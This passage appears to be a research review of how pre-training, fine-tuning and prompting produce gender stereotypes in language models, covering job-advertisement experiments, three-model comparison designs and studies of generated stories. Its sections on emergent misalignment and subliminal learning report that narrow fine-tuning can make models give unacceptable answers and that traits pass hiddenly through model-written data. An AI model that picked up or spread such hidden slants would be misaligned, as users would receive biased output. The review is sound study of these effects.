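The gap between the two models was much smaller on broader tests. The stereotypical model scored 61.0 on StereoSet and 57.9 on CrowS-Pairs, and the anti-stereotypical model scored 58.9 and 52.8. WEAT contains many of the words the researchers had manipulated, while the other two tests cover many more stereotypes. Fine-tuning BERT to reverse some stereotypes therefore left most of the others in place.

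Unaltered BERT scored 60.3 and 57.3 in Thakur and colleagues' tests, so adding stereotypes seems to have raised the scores by less than a point. BERT may already have learned most of these stereotypes from its pre-training text. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from two separate studies.

### The job advertisements

In the tests so far, models had to write at most a word or two. Borchers and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by giving GPT-3 neutral prompts such as "Write a job ad for a plumber" and measuring the wording of the results.

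The researchers first asked GPT-3 for the gender of people in various jobs, 1,000 times per job, and chose 15 jobs based on the answers. Five were almost always male, including plumber and carpenter, five were almost always female, including nurse and secretary, and five were split about evenly, including artist and writer. GPT-3 then wrote 5,400 advertisements for these jobs. For comparison, they collected 1,275 real advertisements from a British job site.

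To score the advertisements, they started with six measures of gendered wording, including Gaucher and colleagues' two word lists. They kept the four that tended to rise and fall together and that they interpreted as male-leaning. These count agentic words, superlatives, words that other researchers had rated for how gendered they are, and words rated for emotion and dominance. The score is

bias = (total count from the four measures) ÷ (4 × number of words)

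The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on 1,163 real advertisements, another on the 127 with the lowest scores, and a third on the 125 with the highest. Each copy wrote about 600 new advertisements. The researchers also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, using prompts that asked for an unbiased advertisement or mentioned diversity. Three people judged whether a sample of 30 advertisements from each group looked real.

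| Source of the advertisements | Bias compared with GPT-3's original ones | Judged to be real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, asked for diversity or no bias | −1.3% | 3% |
| Real advertisements | −15.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on all kinds | −17.1% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned on the least biased | −41.8% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on the most biased | +9.0% | 90% |

Asking the model for less bias had almost no effect on average, although it slightly reduced bias for male-dominated jobs. Fine-tuning the model on 127 carefully chosen advertisements reduced bias by more than 40%.

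Training on the least biased advertisements and training on the most biased ones changed how biased the wording was by about the same amount, in opposite directions. Compared with the copy that learned from all kinds of advertisements, the low-bias copy scored about 30% lower and the high-bias copy about 31% higher. The low-bias effect looks much larger when the baseline is GPT-3's original advertisements, because those were more biased than real ones.

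Fine-tuning made the advertisements about three times as long and added details such as salaries. Both changes lower the share of gendered words without making the rest of the text less gendered. But they happened with fine-tuning in general, so they can't easily explain the difference between the three copies.

A more serious weakness is that the score excludes communal words, which Borchers and colleagues left out because the results for those words were hard to interpret. An advertisement for a nurse could be full of words like "caring" and still count as unbiased. They also used the same score to choose the training advertisements and to judge the results. The experiment shows that the model picked up the kind of wording they selected, but not that its advertisements would appeal equally to men and women.

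### Does a slant spread to unrelated questions?

In these experiments, the altered text and the test covered similar topics. A subtle slant would matter more if it spread to other topics, for example if fine-tuning on job advertisements with agentic wording made more of the engineers in a model's stories men. No direct test of this was found in research from 2025 and 2026, but related studies have looked at other kinds of text.

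In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in other areas too. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test involving gender in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, using examples that were harmless in themselves. They fine-tuned four small chatbots on 1,000 questions and answers about selecting animals by sex, a normal practice in farming. They then asked the chatbots 1,000 questions about gender equality among people, and another language model judged the answers.

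Before fine-tuning, 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers were clearly unacceptable, and afterwards 29% to 51% were. On questions about privacy, the share rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points, and on questions about physical safety it fell. On a general test of harmful behavior, it stayed below 2%. The damage was mostly limited to gender, so a general safety test would probably have missed it.

The researchers deliberately made the test questions resemble the training questions. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They think the model represents the two kinds of question similarly, so training on one also changes its response to the other. A request for a story about an engineer doesn't resemble a question about breeding animals, so these results give little reason to expect an effect on neutral prompts.

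Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from an existing instruction-tuning collection in which the model had to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. A filter for gendered or offensive text would not flag that question. Fine-tuning on the 391 examples led to more unfair answers about groups of people than fine-tuning on 391 random examples from the same collection. One test question was which job applicants to avoid, with options such as older, disabled and immigrant applicants.

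*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one type of bias sometimes reduced other types and sometimes made them worse. The largest changes in both directions were for religion.

### Bias passed on through unrelated text

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a stranger form of spread. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the basic experiment, in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers don't mention owls, but the student often starts to name owls when asked about animals and mention them in answers to everyday questions.

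The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This suggests that the numbers carry traces that mainly affect models built in the same way, rather than a hidden message that any reader could learn.

If gender stereotypes spread this way, developers couldn't remove them from model-written training text by deleting gendered words. A simple test would be to instruct a teacher model to make all engineers men, fine-tune a student model on numbers the teacher generates, and ask the student for stories about engineers. No published test of this kind has come to light, so we don't know whether a link between gender and a job spreads the way a preference for an animal does. The effect also depends on a model having written the text, so it wouldn't explain how a slant in human writing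 spreads.

### How much slanted text does it take?

Changing a small amount of training text can be enough to change a model's answers. Nadkarni and colleagues changed less than 1% of the tokens in a short stretch of pre-training, and Borchers and colleagues used 127 advertisements. The first change was less subtle than the percentage suggests, because pronouns are a small part of any text and the researchers replaced all those of one gender in the selected documents. Lutz and colleagues made an equally extreme change, since every sentence they manipulated either fitted the stereotype or contradicted it.

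The job advertisements are a better test of a subtle slant, because people wrote them for real vacancies and the researchers only selected them. But the researchers compared the two extremes of the range, so they didn't test whether a model would pick up a gap as small as the one Gaucher and colleagues found between advertisements for male- and female-dominated jobs, which was about a quarter of a percentage point.

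Training on more text sometimes has a stronger effect, but not always. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students that trained on more of the teacher's output picked up its animal preference more strongly, while Thakur and colleagues' results were mixed. A few relevant examples can also cancel a slant. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiment, adding 50 good answers about privacy to the 1,000 training examples brought unacceptable answers back to their original level, while adding thousands of general safety examples did not.

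The timing of the changed text also matters. If 75% of the pronouns for engineers in Pythia's training text were "he", and the last 7% of training used only "she", the share of "he" over all of training would fall only to about 70%. A model that gave all its training text equal weight would still clearly favor "he". Yet the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the largest in the experiment, ended up favoring pronouns that went against the stereotype, so the most recent text must have counted for much more than its share.

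That model's answers therefore changed much more than its training text did on average, but not necessarily more than the altered part of that text, which had no masculine pronouns left.

Fine-tuning allows a more direct comparison between a model's output and its training text. The copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on all kinds of advertisements scored about 2% lower for bias than the real advertisements, so it reproduced their bias almost exactly and didn't amplify it. But this is a single average over 15 jobs. A better test would be to fine-tune several copies of a model on advertisements with slightly different amounts of gendered wording, then score the training text and the output for each job in the same way. If the copies' outputs differed more than their training texts did, the model would be amplifying the bias.

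## How can bias learned in later training be told apart from bias already in the base model?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its old job advertisements, and the model then writes 80% of the engineers in its answers as men. The advertisements may not be the cause, because the base model had already learned about engineers from its pre-training text. If the base model wrote 85% of them as men, fine-tuning reduced the bias.

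Inferring the gender balance of training text from a model's answers can also give the reverse of the true picture. OLMo 3's instruction-tuning text links most jobs to men, yet Gadhia and colleagues found that the model wrote about more women after training on it.

Testing the model before and after fine-tuning helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gendered wording. Fine-tuning on advertisements also teaches a model to write in a certain format, at a certain length and about certain kinds of employer, and any of these changes could make "he" more or less common.

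### Comparing three models

To isolate the wording, researchers need to compare three versions of the same model:

- the base model, with no fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned on the slanted text
- a copy fine-tuned on the same text with its gendered wording neutralized, so that "he" becomes "they" and agentic words give way to plainer ones

The two copies must have the same number of examples, in the same order and with the same training settings. All three models must answer the same prompts. If the starting model is already a chatbot, the comparison still works, but it isolates only the effect of the last round of training.

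Here is an invented example:

| Invented figures | "He" for engineers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 70% |
| Copy fine-tuned on neutralized text | 66% |
| Copy fine-tuned on slanted text | 80% |
| The slanted text itself | 75% |

The effect of the gendered wording is the difference between the two copies, 80 − 66 = 14 points. Comparing with the base model would give only 10 points, because fine-tuning on this kind of text without the gendered wording lowers the share of "he" by 4 points. Amplification is a separate question, measured against the slanted text, and is only 80 − 75 = 5 points.

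Whether these differences mean anything depends on the number of answers. For two models that each give n answers, with shares p1 and p2, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

margin = 1.96 × √[ p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n ]

With 200 answers from each model, the margin of error for the 14-point effect is 8.6 points, so the true effect probably lies between 5 and 23 points, clearly above zero. For the amplification, only the model's share is uncertain if the researchers counted the whole text. Its margin of 5.5 points gives a range of 74.5% to 85.5%, which includes the text's 75%, so the apparent amplification could be chance. The researchers would need about 560 answers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points.

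Each copy in the comparison should be trained several times, because chance in training can change a model's measured bias, and collecting more answers from the same copy can't correct for that. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten versions of a small Pythia model whose pre-training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting point and the order of its text. The versions' overall scores on CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, repeated fine-tuning with three seeds and found that some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

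The 14 points also reflect only the effect of the words that the researchers replaced. If the advertisements for engineers describe the work in other ways that suggest a man, those passages are in both copies, and their effect is part of the difference between the neutralized copy and the base model.

The amplification figure can also include bias left over from pre-training. If the base model had started at 85% instead of 70%, a copy that ended at 80% would still be 5 points above the slanted text, even though it had moved towards the text. In the example above, the base model starts below the text, so leftover bias can't explain the excess.

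### Researchers who included the third model

Studies that edit training text often don't include a copy of the model fine-tuned on neutral text or one fine-tuned on the unedited text. Bartl and Leavy, for example, compared their fine-tuned models only with the originals. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, criticize current research for often ignoring the effect of fine-tuning itself. They removed stereotypes from a collection of text and balanced how often it mentioned different groups. They then compared the original models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with copies fine-tuned on the text before and after this cleaning. The cleaning reduced bias in the text but didn't consistently improve the models' scores on bias tests.

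*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses the same design to test whether language learners' mistakes affect a model's bias. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 on 8,978 clean prompts and another on the same prompts with errors added, using identical answers for both. They needed the clean copy because the training answers were short, and learning to write shorter answers could itself change a bias score. On BBQ, a question-answering test of bias, the copy trained on errors was more biased than both the clean copy and the original model, even when the test questions contained no errors. The errors in the training prompts therefore probably raised the bias.

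### What fine-tuning overwrites

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) test what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning mostly preserves a base model's stereotypes. If it does, developers who want fair products have to start with a fair base model. The researchers changed the bias in RoBERTa and then fine-tuned it on two tasks.

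In one task, the model had to name a person's job from an online biography. The collection had over 400,000 biographies covering 28 jobs, and its compilers had removed the pronouns. For each job, the researchers compared how often the model named it correctly for women and for men. In the other task, the model had to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic. The researchers measured how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

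Before fine-tuning a model, Steed and colleagues weakened its associations by adding random noise to its embeddings, using an algorithm to remove bias from the embeddings, or skipping pre-training and starting from random weights. These changes greatly changed the model's bias before fine-tuning but had very little effect on its bias afterwards. Even when they had used the bias-removal algorithm, the fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon if the surgeon was male.

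The version without pre-training had no earlier stereotypes to pass on, yet its pattern of bias across jobs had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the normal version. The biographies alone were therefore enough to teach the model almost the whole pattern. For toxic comments the correlation was 0.64, but the model without pre-training was also much worse at that task, with an accuracy of 67% instead of 94%.

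A statistical analysis of the job task supported the same conclusion. When women's share of the biographies for a job was 10% higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large change in the model's pronoun preferences before fine-tuning was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate, in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

Developers may not be able to fix the bias just by balancing the number of men and women in each job in the fine-tuning text. When Steed and colleagues did this, the pattern of bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two versions. Balancing the numbers doesn't change what the biographies say, and female surgeons' biographies may still differ from male surgeons' in many ways.

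The researchers got a clearer answer by deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data. The pre-trained model kept nearly the same biases (a correlation of 0.93). It classified the single word "gay" as toxic, although it had never seen the word during fine-tuning. In the model without pre-training, the same deletion removed the old pattern (a correlation of 0.09). However, that model could still learn the same biases if even a small number of mentions were left in the data.

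Either pre-training or fine-tuning can therefore be enough to produce the bias by itself. When both teach the same stereotype, removing it from one leaves the other in place, so the experiment seems to show that the removed source didn't matter. In the three-model comparison, a small difference between the two copies likewise shows only that the slanted wording added little to what this base model had already learned. The same wording could still bias a model that hadn't yet learned the stereotype.

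### What prompting leaves in place

Most people adapt a model to a task by prompting it, perhaps with a few worked examples, rather than fine-tuning it, so its weights stay the same. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how much bias carries over when models are adapted this way, using Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3.

Researchers tested each model on 3,160 WinoBias sentences. They first checked which of two jobs the model gave a higher probability of being the one the pronoun referred to, then asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. A job's bias score was the difference between how often the model picked it for male and for female pronouns. Across 40 jobs, the correlation between the scores before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model, and at least 0.97 when the prompt asked for step-by-step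 reasoning.

Changing the worked examples made little difference to the pattern. Llama 3 8B received between 20 and 100 examples that fitted the stereotypes, contradicted them or mixed the two, and the correlation never fell below 0.90. Biases about other groups carried over less consistently, with lowest correlations of 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

The pattern can remain even when the bias gets much weaker. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10 when the researchers asked a direct question, but the correlation was still 0.94.

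Prompts can also override the pattern if they are explicit enough, though not reliably. When the researchers began the prompt with statements that reversed the usual stereotypes, the correlation dropped to −0.62 in Llama 3 8B but remained at 0.87 in Falcon.

### Why both results can be true

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they changed different things. Steed and colleagues trained a model on thousands of labelled examples that had their own gender patterns, and this training could overwrite the model's existing associations. Sivakumar and colleagues changed only the prompt, so the model had only a few examples to learn from and there was little to override its existing associations.

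The two studies also measured bias differently. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same score before and after prompting, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun preferences in short templates with accuracy on biographies, and still found a correlation of 0.43 across jobs in the ordinary pre-trained model. Most of that correlation seemed to arise because the pre-training text and the biographies contained the same stereotypes.

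Correlation can't show whether a base model's bias causes the later bias. Steed and colleagues tested this by altering the base model's bias and checking whether the bias after fine-tuning changed. Sivakumar and colleagues did no such test and make no causal claim.

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, repeated the causal test with newer models, including Llama 3.1. They trained the models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. In Llama, the gap between the two fell from 56 points to 6. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's employment, income or credit risk from a written description that included their sex.

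Reducing bias before fine-tuning made the models fairer on 23 of 27 comparisons, but most of the gains were small. When Llama predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap between men and women fell only from 30.8 points to 30.3, even though the earlier training had removed about nine tenths of Llama's bias on the loan questions. The income records themselves contain a gender gap, and a model that learns to predict them accurately will learn much of it. On a small set of credit records, two of Llama's three fairness measures got considerably worse.

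These results are closer to those of Steed and colleagues than they appear from the count of 23. However, neither study had a fine-tuned model write about an engineer whose gender was not stated. That task has no correct label to move the answer towards the fine-tuning data, so more of the base model's bias might remain.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Another way to separate the two sources is to fine-tune two base models separately on each of two datasets. The bias should be similar in models that share a dataset if it comes from fine-tuning, and in models that share a base if it comes from pre-training.

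Itzhak and colleagues finetuned OLMo 7B and T5 on each other's instruction-tuning data as well as their own, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Only a few of these biases, including stereotyping, concern social groups.

To compare the two explanations, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped by base model and by fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03. The base model mattered more, but 0.10 is still low, so models with the same base differed a lot from each other. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

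One of the biases shows how a base model's own answers can be misleading. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. On one measure of this tendency, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive, so something in the base models that hadn't shown up in their answers had determined the direction.

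The researchers can't identify the cause from this design because OLMo and T5 differ in structure and size as well as pre-training text. They also used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which may leave more of the base model intact than full fine-tuning does.

In other models, bias depends more on the fine-tuning data. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examines programs that judge whether Bengali text is positive or negative. Fine-tuning the same base model on different datasets changed the direction of its gender bias. Fine-tuning on one dataset also biased one base model towards Indian identities and another towards Bangladeshi ones. The effect of a dataset can therefore depend on the base model, so the results of a three-model comparison with a single base model may not apply to others.

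### Looking inside the models

Yahia and colleagues compared more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias scores rose most sharply within about the first 7% of pre-training. They then stayed fairly stable, including through instruction tuning and preference training.

The researchers also tested whether models before and after this later training store stereotypes in the same way. They gave a model pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not, and measured how much it preferred the stereotypical one. Next they scrambled the word for the person or group, which weakened the preference. Finally, they restored the model's internal activity at one point and measured how much of the preference came back:

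recovery = (restored − scrambled) ÷ (original − scrambled)

A result of 1 means that the preference came back completely, and 0 means that it didn't come back at all. In the key test, the base model received activity from the chatbot, or the reverse. This restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity did, so the two versions seem to represent these stereotypes in much the same way.

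*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) provides similar evidence. Weight changes that reduced bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral also reduced it in their instruction-tuned versions, without new training.

The rise in the number of women in OLMo 3's stories doesn't contradict this, because Yahia and colleagues measured preferences between ready-made sentences, not the gender of invented characters. Those preferences changed a little. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

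### When adaptation makes bias worse

Later training can also strengthen a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of how models rate job applicants, tested OLMo 3 after each training stage. Age bias got significantly worse during instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards. The base model slightly favored Black applicants, but this advantage disappeared at the same stage. The study doesn't include a copy of the model trained on neutralized text, so it doesn't show what in the instruction-tuning data caused these changes.

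Medical chatbots are a more specialized case. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) reduced 958 patient records from a French hospital to facts about the patients' lives, such as job, marital status and smoking. They rewrote job titles to include both genders, then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. The prompt asks for a gender, so it isn't neutral, but the facts don't state one.

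The bias score was the typical distance of the guesses from 4, weighted toward confident guesses, and it was positive if the guesses leaned male overall. Three of the models, which had extra training on medical material, leaned the same way as the general chatbots they were compared with but had slightly higher scores.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean stronger stereotypes about jobs. A model that answered 7 for every patient would get the maximum score of 3 without linking gender to any job. In a smaller sample of 100 patients, the researchers looked at groups of jobs and compared the two medical models based on Llama with the general Llama chatbot. Med42 linked male guesses to certain jobs more strongly than the chatbot did, and OpenBioLLM linked them less strongly. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the medical training data may explain the difference.

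The comparison can't confirm that. Med42 and OpenBioLLM started from Llama 3, but the general chatbot in the study was the later Llama 3.3, so some of the differences may come from changes between the two versions. The study also didn't include a copy trained on neutralized medical text.

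## What do current chatbots write when the prompt leaves gender open?

In 2023, chatbots still followed old gender stereotypes closely. Kotek and colleagues gave four of them ambiguous sentences about pairs of workers, and the chatbots were three to six times as likely to pick the job stereotypically associated with the pronoun's gender. Their answers were more skewed than both job statistics and human ratings, mainly for women. When names removed the ambiguity, as with Mary the doctor and John the nurse, the chatbots got at least 97% of the answers right.

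Later studies leave more to the model by letting it invent the person, and their results seem to contradict each other. Chatbots now make most of the workers in their stories women, but almost none of their talking animals are female.

### Mostly women in stories about jobs

Chen and colleagues collected 7,950 stories about people in different occupations from each of ten models. In the median occupation, men made up less than 20% of the main characters, and less than 10% in some models. Their overall share was higher because a few jobs remained heavily male. Compared with US labour statistics, men's share was on average 14 percentage points too low in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 29 points too low in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Lawyers were mostly women in the stories, although slightly more than half are men in reality. But the ranking of jobs by men's share matched human stereotypes more closely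 than the actual workforce.

The researchers told the models to include the character's full name, which made it hard to leave gender open. They then used software to infer gender from the names, and its results matched their own labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

Other studies found the same lean towards women, but its size varies. *More of the Same*, by Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, reports more women than men in generated biographies. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), which covers 25 occupations, women were the majority in more jobs than men were, but the overall difference was only about 2%. The older GPT-3.5 leaned slightly towards men. According to *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), it made 188 of 360 workers men, although 90% of its nurses were women.

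In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected far more data, over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Their prompt wasn't strictly neutral because it included a field for gender, which required the models to choose a gender in every profile.

The models rarely varied that choice. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini 89%. Real occupations are much more mixed, so the models exaggerated the majority in most jobs, whichever gender it was. Truck drivers and electricians were male more often than in the labour statistics, and nurses and childcare workers were female more often.

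In 27 of 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender in the model's profiles differed from the real majority. In 20 of those, a mostly male job became mostly female. Women are 23% of chefs in the labour statistics but between 59% and 100% in the four models' profiles. Gemini had the most reversals. It made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality, and 85% of software developers, compared with 20%.

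Women gained most in professional jobs, while men kept or increased their share of manual ones. An average over all jobs hides this pattern. Gadhia and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 3, where stating that a character had a university degree doubled the odds that the model would write about a woman.

### Almost no women in stories about animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh asked six models to continue a short story that began "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.'" The animal was one of seven species, and the destination was a river, a farm, a kitchen or a store. Changing the models' temperature setting made little difference. The models wrote 23,800 stories of up to three sentences each.

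Software then matched the pronouns in each story to the animal. It found masculine pronouns in 40.6% of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2%. The rest used "it" or just repeated the animal's name. The true share of feminine characters may be even lower, because the researchers checked a sample and found that a fifth of the stories labelled feminine were mislabelled.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The last column of the table leaves out stories that don't specify a gender.

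| Source | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

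The models chose "he" in 11.5% to 65.2% of stories, depending on the model, but all of them rarely chose "she". More than half of the feminine characters were cats, and only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female.

The masculine shares for people (39.9%) and models (40.6%) are similar partly by coincidence, because the people wrote only about a trip to the river, while the models also wrote about other settings. In the models' river stories, the shares were 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine. The models therefore wrote fewer male characters than people did in the same setting, and proportionally far fewer female characters. Women's share of the gendered stories was 8% for the models and 25% for the people.

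The human figures also come from an unusual sample. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who answered an invitation on social media or by email for a chance to win merchandise. Of the 1,037 who gave their gender, 578 were women. Unlike the models, the respondents saw an introduction about a study from the 1980s, which hid the survey's purpose. A different group of people might have written more or fewer female animals, but only a very different group would bring the human figure down to 2%.

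### Did developers correct only the stories about jobs?

One possible explanation for both results is that developers trained their models to write about more women at work because they knew researchers and journalists were testing them on doctors and nurses. In some jobs, this training may have overcorrected and reversed the bias. The old preference for "he" may have survived in stories about animals such as bears because nobody was testing those. Finkley and colleagues chose animal stories partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them.

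The two studies' results differ even for GPT-4o, which was tested in both. In its job stories, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points below the labour statistics, while its animal stories had 14 masculine characters for every feminine one. So the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference.

It is harder to establish whether later training caused the contrast. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, a base model from before developers trained chatbots this way. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. This fits the idea that later training caused the contrast, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller, learned from different text, and had never learned to follow instructions.

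*Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)* examined six models' decisions about people, such as job candidates, and all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women. It suggests overcorrection as a possible cause but has no direct evidence for it. A cleaner test, according to the paper, could compare a base model with its later versions or check whether the preference for women holds for engineers as well as nurses.

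Gadhia and colleagues made the first comparison for stories, using OLMo 3, and the result supports only half of the explanation. Later training did raise the odds of a female character, and Thaler and colleagues had also found more women in the answers of chatbots built on OLMo 7B than in those of its base model. But OLMo 3's base model already leaned towards women, so much of the lean was there before any correction could have happened. Most of the later rise came with instruction tuning, after which the odds were 2.3 times the base model's (margin of error 1.7 to 3.1). By the end of training they were 3.1 times the base model's (2.1 to 4.6), but the two ranges overlap, so the last two stages may have added nothing.

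The instruction-tuning text links most jobs to men, so it doesn't look like a correction either. The researchers didn't examine the preference data. Yet the finished OLMo 3 chatbot made only 3.2% of its animals female, so it shows the same contrast as GPT-4o.

The second comparison is also mixed. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, Gemini raised women's share of both engineers and nurses, but all four models assigned the manual trades to men. The researchers see signs of overcorrection in the reversals. A developer who worried mainly about women in science and the professions could have produced this pattern, as could training text with many recent articles about female scientists and few about female electricians.

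The training text could also explain why the animal characters differ from the human ones. *Neutrality Bites* cites earlier research that found female human characters became more common in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animal characters did not. A model that learned from such books would make its human characters female more often than its animal characters, even if no one had corrected it for gender bias.

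English grammar adds to the difference, because a writer can call a bear "it" but would insult an engineer by doing so. One prompt also asked for a full name, while the other asked for at most three sentences about an animal that already had a label.

Finkley and colleagues expected that developers had not adjusted how models write animal stories, yet they interpret the many neutral answers in those stories as a possible safeguard against bias. Both could be true if models learned to avoid gender in general and this carried over to animals, but then the animal stories don't show how the models behaved before developers intervened.

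Researchers could easily test this directly. They could give the same model the same opening sentence with a bear, an engineer or a person with no stated job as the character, then repeat the test with a request for the character's full name. If the engineer became a woman and the bear stayed male when the wording was otherwise identical, the difference would have to come from the choice of character. *Neutrality Bites* acknowledges that it has no such comparison with human characters.

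### The same phrases in ten models

The idea of overcorrection draws heavily on an earlier experiment. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes. In 17 pairs, they used stereotypes to suggest a girl in one sentence and a boy in the other, for example by mentioning a doll and a Superman figure. The other three pairs stated the gender, as a check. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imagine who wrote each sentence and give a name, age and gender, repeating each request ten times.

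This is not a neutral prompt, since the sentences contain clues and the request asks for a gender. It tests how readily a model goes against a stereotype, and in which direction. The score is the average distance between the stereotypical answer and the model's answer:

inclusivity = average of |stereotypical answer − model's answer|

A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. A score of 0 means the model always followed the stereotype, and a score of 1 means it always chose the opposite gender.

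GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on the masculine sentences and 0.05 on the feminine ones. It attributed football to girls about as often as to boys, but almost never attributed ballet to a boy. The gap was smaller in GPT-4 (0.31 and 0.04) and GPT-4o (0.25 and 0.03). When a child had drawn a self-portrait as a boy, GPT-3.5 still identified the child as a girl in nine out of ten answers.

Fulgu and Capraro think later training taught the models to put girls in boys' roles but not boys in girls' roles. In five of the nine wrong answers about the self-portrait, the chatbot mentioned diversity as a reason. This is weak evidence, because chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Kotek and colleagues, for example, found that models used the same rule of grammar to justify opposite choices.

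Some of the masculine sentences also aren't very masculine, since plenty of girls like blue or play football. One "boy" sentence is about a child who wants long hair although their mother wants it short. GPT-4o attributed it to a girl nine times out of ten, perhaps because of the stereotype that girls have long hair. The study didn't include human guesses of the writers' gender, so there is no human baseline for how uneven the answers should be.

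In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated the test with the same sentences on ten newer models. The first two columns of figures show the inclusivity scores.

| Model | Masculine sentences | Feminine sentences | Which stereotype the model broke more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 | Masculine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Masculine |
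| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.16 | No clear difference |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.14 | 0.16 | No clear difference |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | No clear difference |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.09 | 0.08 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.04 | 0.32 | Feminine |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 0.31 | Feminine |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Feminine |

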